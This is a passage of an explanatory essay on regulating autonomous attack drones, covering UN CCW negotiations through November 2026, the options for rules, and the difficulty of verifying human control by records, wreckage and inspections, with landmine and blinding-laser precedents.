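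If one person can check the attacks of at most 13 drones, as calculated earlier, an attack with 10,000 drones needs about 770 operators, some of whom might refuse or warn somebody. Without approval for each strike, a much smaller crew could carry out the attack.

Paul Scharre replied within weeks in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017). He argued that the film relied on four doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments couldn't keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise attacks on that scale. Russell and three colleagues published a rebuttal the next month.

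Ukraine and Russia each reported making more than a million drones in 2024, mostly for human pilots to use against soldiers. Nets, jammers and interceptors protect some roads and towns in Ukraine, but many drones still get through. UN monitors counted 395 civilians killed by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. A UN commission found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to crimes against humanity. The pilots in those attacks could see their victims on a screen, but human control didn't protect people whom the pilots meant to kill.

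Scharre has been mostly right about terrorists so far. The closest case is an October 2023 attack on a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, in which drones killed 89 people, according to the country's health ministry. Nobody claimed responsibility, and there is no sign that the drones chose their own targets. Ukraine smuggled more than 100 drones deep into Russia for its attack on the bomber bases, but its state intelligence service needed about 18 months to prepare.

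As of December 2026, nobody has documented a mass killing by autonomous drones. Comparing them to weapons of mass destruction also understates the work needed for such an attack, because small drones must take off near their victims and each carries so little explosive that an attacker needs a great many.

Russell's argument is most convincing for a ruler who wants to attack a besieged city or a domestic opponent but can't rely on enough soldiers to do it. Chip controls and suppliers' policies would do little to protect the people under attack, because the ruler would already own a large stock of drones and their software.

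## Agreeing on international rules and checking compliance

Export controls and a supplier's terms of use do little to restrain a government that already owns the drones and their software. Rules agreed with other governments might still restrain it, but only if they cover what it wants to do and somebody can tell when it breaks them. States have so far worked mostly on what the rules should cover.

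### Four kinds of rule

Governments can rely on the existing law of war, sign a political declaration, add a protocol to the CCW, or write a separate treaty.

The law of war already applies to every state and armed group that fights, so relying on it leaves nobody out. But it lets each army decide how long a weapon may search a town, or how good a target profile has to be. Two armies can both claim to distinguish civilians from fighters while one launches drones that the other would never approve.

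States can adopt a declaration quickly because no parliament has to ratify it, but they can abandon it just as quickly. The United States launched one on military AI in 2023, with commitments on legal reviews, testing and the ability to switch systems off. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a set of principles on military AI, and the United States and China were among those that didn't.

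A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. The convention's 128 members adopt protocols by consensus, so any member can block a new one. The most recent protocol dates from 2003. The convention also covers only armed conflict, so it does not apply to weapons used in ordinary policing.

States can avoid the veto by negotiating a separate treaty. A group of willing states can write one, as happened with anti-personnel mines in 1997, or the UN General Assembly can start talks by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes a treaty with a general duty to keep "meaningful human control over the use of force", worded to cover policing too. The treaty would ban developing, producing and using the worst weapons.

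| Option | Who can block it | Whom it binds | Who or what it would probably leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Nobody; it already applies | Everyone who fights | Nobody, but each state interprets it |
| Political declaration | Nobody | Nobody, legally | Any state that dislikes the terms |
| CCW protocol | Any of 128 states | States that join | Police use, and major powers if the terms are strict |
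| Separate treaty | Nobody, if its organisers allow majority votes | States that join | The United States, Russia and other large makers of the weapons |

Governments therefore have to trade strict terms against wide membership. A protocol that the United States and Russia would accept may add little to existing law, and they won't be bound by a treaty that adds a lot. States can adopt both, as they did for mines, but diplomats who want a treaty have so far put most of their effort into the CCW.

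### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's members first discussed autonomous weapons at informal meetings in 2014. In 2016, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any member could attend (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles. They affirmed that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for using them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Under the principles, states should also review new weapons, protect them from hackers and terrorists, and avoid describing them as if they were human. The principles forbid nothing that was previously lawful, which helps explain why every member could accept them.

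The group then failed to agree on a report in 2021, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*. Two years later, its members asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a set of voluntary guidelines, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same text.

They worked on it for 30 days over three years, chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands. Meanwhile, support for treaty negotiations grew. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group. By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states.

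### The September 2026 text

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted its final text on September 4, 2026. The text is weaker than the group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft it had provisionally agreed on the previous December. The fullest account of the final version is in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

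| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | Prohibits their use | Has no such prohibition |
| Autonomous attacks on people | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| Mission limits | Target types, duration, area and number of attacks; a set perimeter; military objects only | Appropriate limits on scale, target types, duration and area |
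| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism such as self-destruction | A way to stop or disable it, as far as feasible |
| Ethics | "Due regard" for ethical considerations | Removed |

The final text mostly repeats prohibitions that the law of war already applies to every weapon, such as the ban on attacking civilians. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC concluded that the group had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had only confirmed general principles. The text includes neither of the bans the ICRC had proposed, one on unpredictable weapons and one on weapons that attack people, although the first had wide support.

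American and Russian diplomats made many of the last changes, according to a Washington Post investigation that China's state news agency summarised in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026). On the last day of the talks, they pushed to delete a reference to ethics, a requirement that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. The meeting was closed, with the UN's cameras off. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the edits. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) adds that the revisions took place in the final 15 hours.

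The Post relied partly on three anonymous sources, but Austria's delegate had already made a similar complaint in public the week after the talks ended. According to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the delegate said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

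A government may follow a rule at home and still refuse to let other governments hold it to that rule, which would explain the American position. Several of the deleted provisions resemble the Pentagon's own 2023 directive, but the Pentagon can rewrite that directive whenever it likes, and in September it was doing so.

The text keeps a requirement for human judgement and control, whose purpose In den Bosch described as ensuring that the weapons comply with the law of war. This makes control a means to lawful attacks, so the text gives no reason to keep a person involved if a machine could apply the law equally well. Nor does the requirement address objections to autonomous killing on grounds of dignity.

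Its definition may also fail to cover some weapons. It includes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, except when the people planning or carrying out the attack decide on the specific target and the time. This exception sensibly excludes a cruise missile fired at a particular bunker. But the Russian operators in Zaporizhzhia reportedly chose the petrol station and when to launch the drone, and left only the exact point of impact to the software. Russia could argue that the station was the specific target and that the definition doesn't apply.

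According to another UN transcript, Türkiye told the group that the elements create no new legal obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text fell short of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Both are right, because the text has no legal force, but its definition and list of limits would still save negotiators some time.

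### What governments wanted next

On October 29 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and decides by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). China abstained. The United States had voted for a milder resolution on the subject in 2024.

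The resolution didn't say that the instrument should be binding, so the 163 votes for it don't show how many governments favour a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published during the November conference, gives a better estimate, although Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating a treaty.

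Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully covers weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. That would let every army define its own standard, which is roughly the situation today. Russia also called the CCW the best forum for the subject and said any other forum would be counterproductive.

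The United States argued in a working paper of November 4 that a non-binding document would be best because states could apply it at once and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomy used well could reduce the danger to civilians. The point about revision is fair, since a detailed treaty written in 2016 would not have covered most of what has happened in Ukraine. But negotiators can put the technical details in an annex that is easier to amend, and states can follow voluntary guidelines while they negotiate.

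China welcomed the September text and supported developing rules within the CCW, but asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Its abstention in October was consistent with this position and with the ambiguity of its earlier papers.

Britain also praised the text and wanted to preserve the consensus behind it, but did not call for treaty negotiations. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were among the countries resisting binding rules. Stanciuc also describes two intermediate positions: France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

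Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who chaired the committee handling the subject, proposed allowing two years instead. He was seeking a compromise as chair, so his proposal doesn't necessarily reflect his government's preference.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
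| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted in November | Instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It had used a similar tactic two years earlier, when it held up the rules of procedure to limit the role of observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). This time the members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and talked informally for the whole week.

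Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed during the last night. Løvold favours a treaty, but the account is specific and fits what the conference's president said afterwards. On Friday afternoon the text called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. This became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then an instrument without that presumption. At about two in the morning, members were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Negotiators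 announced the deal an hour later, on November 21.

The decision gives the expert group two years to draft, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states should put that into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. It will meet on March 1–5 and from August 30 to September 3, 2027, and for ten more days in 2028. Its report to the members' 2028 meeting must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the September text as the basis for this work.

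### Progress or collapse

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". The headline of Mills (2026), *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, presents the same result as a failure. It also implies that there will be a binding treaty in 2028, but nobody has agreed to that.

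The argument that the talks are progressing is based on what the group has to produce. In 2021 the members told it to elaborate "possible measures", according to the UN's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). In 2023 its task was to produce a set of elements, and now it must produce a whole instrument. Conference president Julien Thöni told AFP that the process should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows states to regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). For the first time, the group must also make a recommendation on legal form.

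Critics reply that a group working by consensus can recommend a protocol only if Russia and the United States do not block it, and that the members must then also agree by consensus. The group also has only 20 days for the harder task, compared with 30 for the easier one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

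Much of the argument concerned the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which probably matters less than it seemed to at the time. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. The committee negotiated for several years, and the Assembly adopted a binding treaty in 2024. The more serious loss for the states that wanted a treaty is that the November decision specifies only an instrument, whereas the 2019 resolution specified a convention.

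The talks continue with a text, dates and a deadline, so "collapse" is the wrong word, but the obstacle has not changed. That would change if Russia or the United States accepted a specific prohibition in 2027, or if enough other governments decided to negotiate elsewhere. According to a Brazilian diplomat quoted by Politico, supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. That fear will be weaker in 2028 if they have already begun to prepare a separate treaty.

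### Two identical drones

If states banned drones that choose human targets by themselves but allowed drones whose operators choose each one, a legal drone and an illegal one could come out of the same factory with the same camera, computer and explosive. The difference would be whether the drone waits for an operator to confirm the target, so an inspector couldn't find out how many drones were illegal by counting them.

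Inspectors who read a drone's software would learn only how that drone worked on that day. The army could load a different version that evening and send it to thousands of drones within a week. It would also have good reason to keep its code from inspectors, because anyone who has the recognition software can work out how to fool it.

Hardware provides a few clues about whether a drone is under human control. An operator can't approve an attack after launch if the drone has neither a radio nor an optical fibre, so a large stock of such drones would be a reason to ask how their targets are chosen. But these drones might also fly to coordinates that a person chose, as cruise missiles do. And a drone with a working radio may still attack without an operator's approval.

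Staffing can be more revealing. In the earlier example, one operator could check the requests of at most 13 drones, so an army with 50 trained operators could supervise no more than 650 at once. If it attacked with 2,000 drones making requests at the same rate, its operators could not have checked every strike properly. Training schools and duty rosters are harder to change overnight than software, though an army could still register untrained personnel as operators.

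The draft texts barely address any of this. The December version asked states to have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents, which means an army suspected of an unlawful attack would investigate itself. It also encouraged states to exchange information about their legal reviews voluntarily.

### Sealed records

In a 2013 paper on compliance with a possible autonomous weapons treaty, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a protected record of each attack. In outline, such a scheme could work like this:

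1. The launch station saves its log of the attack, including the operator's decisions.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the record, like the one that protects approved software, and sends only the fingerprint to an international body.
3. If an attack looks suspicious, the body asks the army for the full record.
4. The body recalculates the fingerprint. If it matches, nobody has altered the record since the army deposited it.

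The army reveals very little unless someone asks about a particular attack. It can add a random number to each record so that nobody can check guesses about its contents against the fingerprint. It can also combine a day's records under one fingerprint, which hides the number of attacks. Later, it can prove that a particular record was included without showing the others.

Such a scheme would stop an army from inventing an operator's decision after a scandal, but not from inventing one beforehand. A short program could write "target confirmed" into every record, with a plausible name and a delay of six to ten seconds, and the fingerprint would still match because nobody had altered the records afterward.

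Random checks have the same limit. Imagine that an army records 10,000 attacks and that in 1 out of 100 no operator made a decision. Inspectors who open 300 records at random have a chance of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

of finding at least one violation, provided that the records are honest. The checks would therefore work against a careless unit whose headquarters wants it to obey the treaty. Against a headquarters that has decided to cheat, they would find nothing.

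To catch deliberate cheating, investigators need evidence that the army doesn't control, and the obvious source is wreckage. If each drone carries a serial number, they can use it to check whether the attack has a record. If 1 attack in 20 is missing from the records, tracing the wreckage of 60 randomly chosen attacks would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one unrecorded attack. In a war, though, the sample won't be random, because the side under attack holds the wreckage and will hand over the pieces that suit it. Many drones also leave nothing with a readable number.

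### Inspection after an incident

The investigation of the Zaporizhzhia strike is the closest thing to a trial of such an inspection. Ukrainian investigators found good evidence in the wreckage that nobody was steering the drones by radio, but they could not establish what, if anything, the drone that hit the wall had selected as a target. They also found target-recognition code, which basic encryption would have hidden.

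A neutral team with a right to Russian records could have asked for the mission file and the launch order, which would show what the operators had told the drone to look for. Its findings would also have been more credible than those of officials from a country at war. Russia would have had good reason to refuse, so a treaty would have to specify what happens when a country refuses. If members treated a missing record as a violation, armies would have a strong incentive to keep records, but an enemy could make accusations just to force them to reveal secrets.

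| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting weapons | Total stocks, and drones with no link | Which software they run |
| Reading software | What one drone would do that day | The next update |
| Sealed records | Changes made after an attack | Records that were false from the start, and attacks with no record |
| Examining wreckage | Parts, serial numbers, unencrypted code | Encrypted code, and often the final target choice |
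| Visiting a unit | Too few operators for the number of drones | Operators who approve without looking |

Experience with chemical weapons suggests that checking compliance would be politically difficult. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise inspection of another member's territory, but none has done so in almost three decades. International investigators established that attackers used sarin in Syria, partly because the gas leaves traces in soil and blood. An autonomous attack leaves no such trace, because the wounds are the same whether a person or a machine chose the victim.

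### What the landmine ban can teach

The 1997 mine treaty bans mines designed to explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". In the terms used for autonomous weapons, such mines have a crude target profile for human beings, so most governments have already given up one kind of weapon that attacks people by itself.

The treaty's members have faced a version of the identical-drone problem. A Claymore is a small mine that fires steel balls in one direction. The treaty bans it when a tripwire sets it off but allows the same mine when a soldier sets it off with a switch. To deal with this, some members kept the mines but got rid of the tripwire fuses. An inspector can see that change, and an army can't reverse it as easily as a change to software.

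Compliance with limits on autonomous weapons would be harder to check than compliance with the mine treaty. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, often in front of witnesses, and a country that changed its mind would have to buy or build new ones. A government that deleted its autonomous targeting software could restore it from a copy within hours. Mines also stay in the ground, where deminers can find them and identify the type, whereas an attack drone usually destroys itself. Even when mines are found, governments can disagree about when they were laid. In 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines that had wounded Thai soldiers near the border, and Cambodia replied that they were left over from earlier wars.

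The mine treaty has about 160 members, but they don't include the United States, Russia or China. Supporters hope that a ban will influence such countries anyway by stigmatizing the weapon, and *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* makes this argument for autonomous weapons. The argument has some support, since the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the Gulf War of 1991, although it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. But Russia has used them heavily in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, had complied with the treaty for years but left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they thought they might need the mines.

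A treaty banning autonomous drones would come under military pressure from the start. When states banned anti-personnel mines, many generals thought they could manage without them. Few generals watching the war in Ukraine think they could manage without software that lets a drone finish an attack when its signal is jammed. This is a good reason to ban something narrower than autonomy.

### Blinding lasers

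The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers looks like the more encouraging precedent. Its members, which numbered 111 in May 2026 according to 日本時事新聞, include China, Russia and the United States. It has no inspections, but no army is known to have used blinding lasers regularly since.

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Armies may keep rangefinders and other lasers that could damage someone's eyes by accident. Negotiators thus banned weapons built for one purpose without banning the technology, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to do the same. Violations would be fairly easy to notice, because large numbers of soldiers with burned retinas would be hard to explain in any other way.

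But hardly anyone wanted blinding weapons, because blinding an enemy soldier has little advantage over shooting him. The major powers gave up almost nothing and had little reason to cheat. A drone that recognises people and attacks them when it loses contact with its operator could be very useful against infantry, and a government that suspected its enemy of secretly using such drones would be tempted to use them too.

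It would still be worth looking for evidence that a weapon was designed to target people. To recognise people, the software usually has to include "person" among its object types or have some other way of picking them out, and somebody has to train it, test it on pictures of soldiers and explain it to the troops. Those steps leave files, manuals and witnesses, any of which may reach investigators through capture or a whistleblower. A list of target types that includes people is about the closest thing a drone has to a mine's tripwire fuse as evidence of that purpose. However, a general-purpose model that can already recognise almost anything may need only a sentence of instructions instead of such a list.
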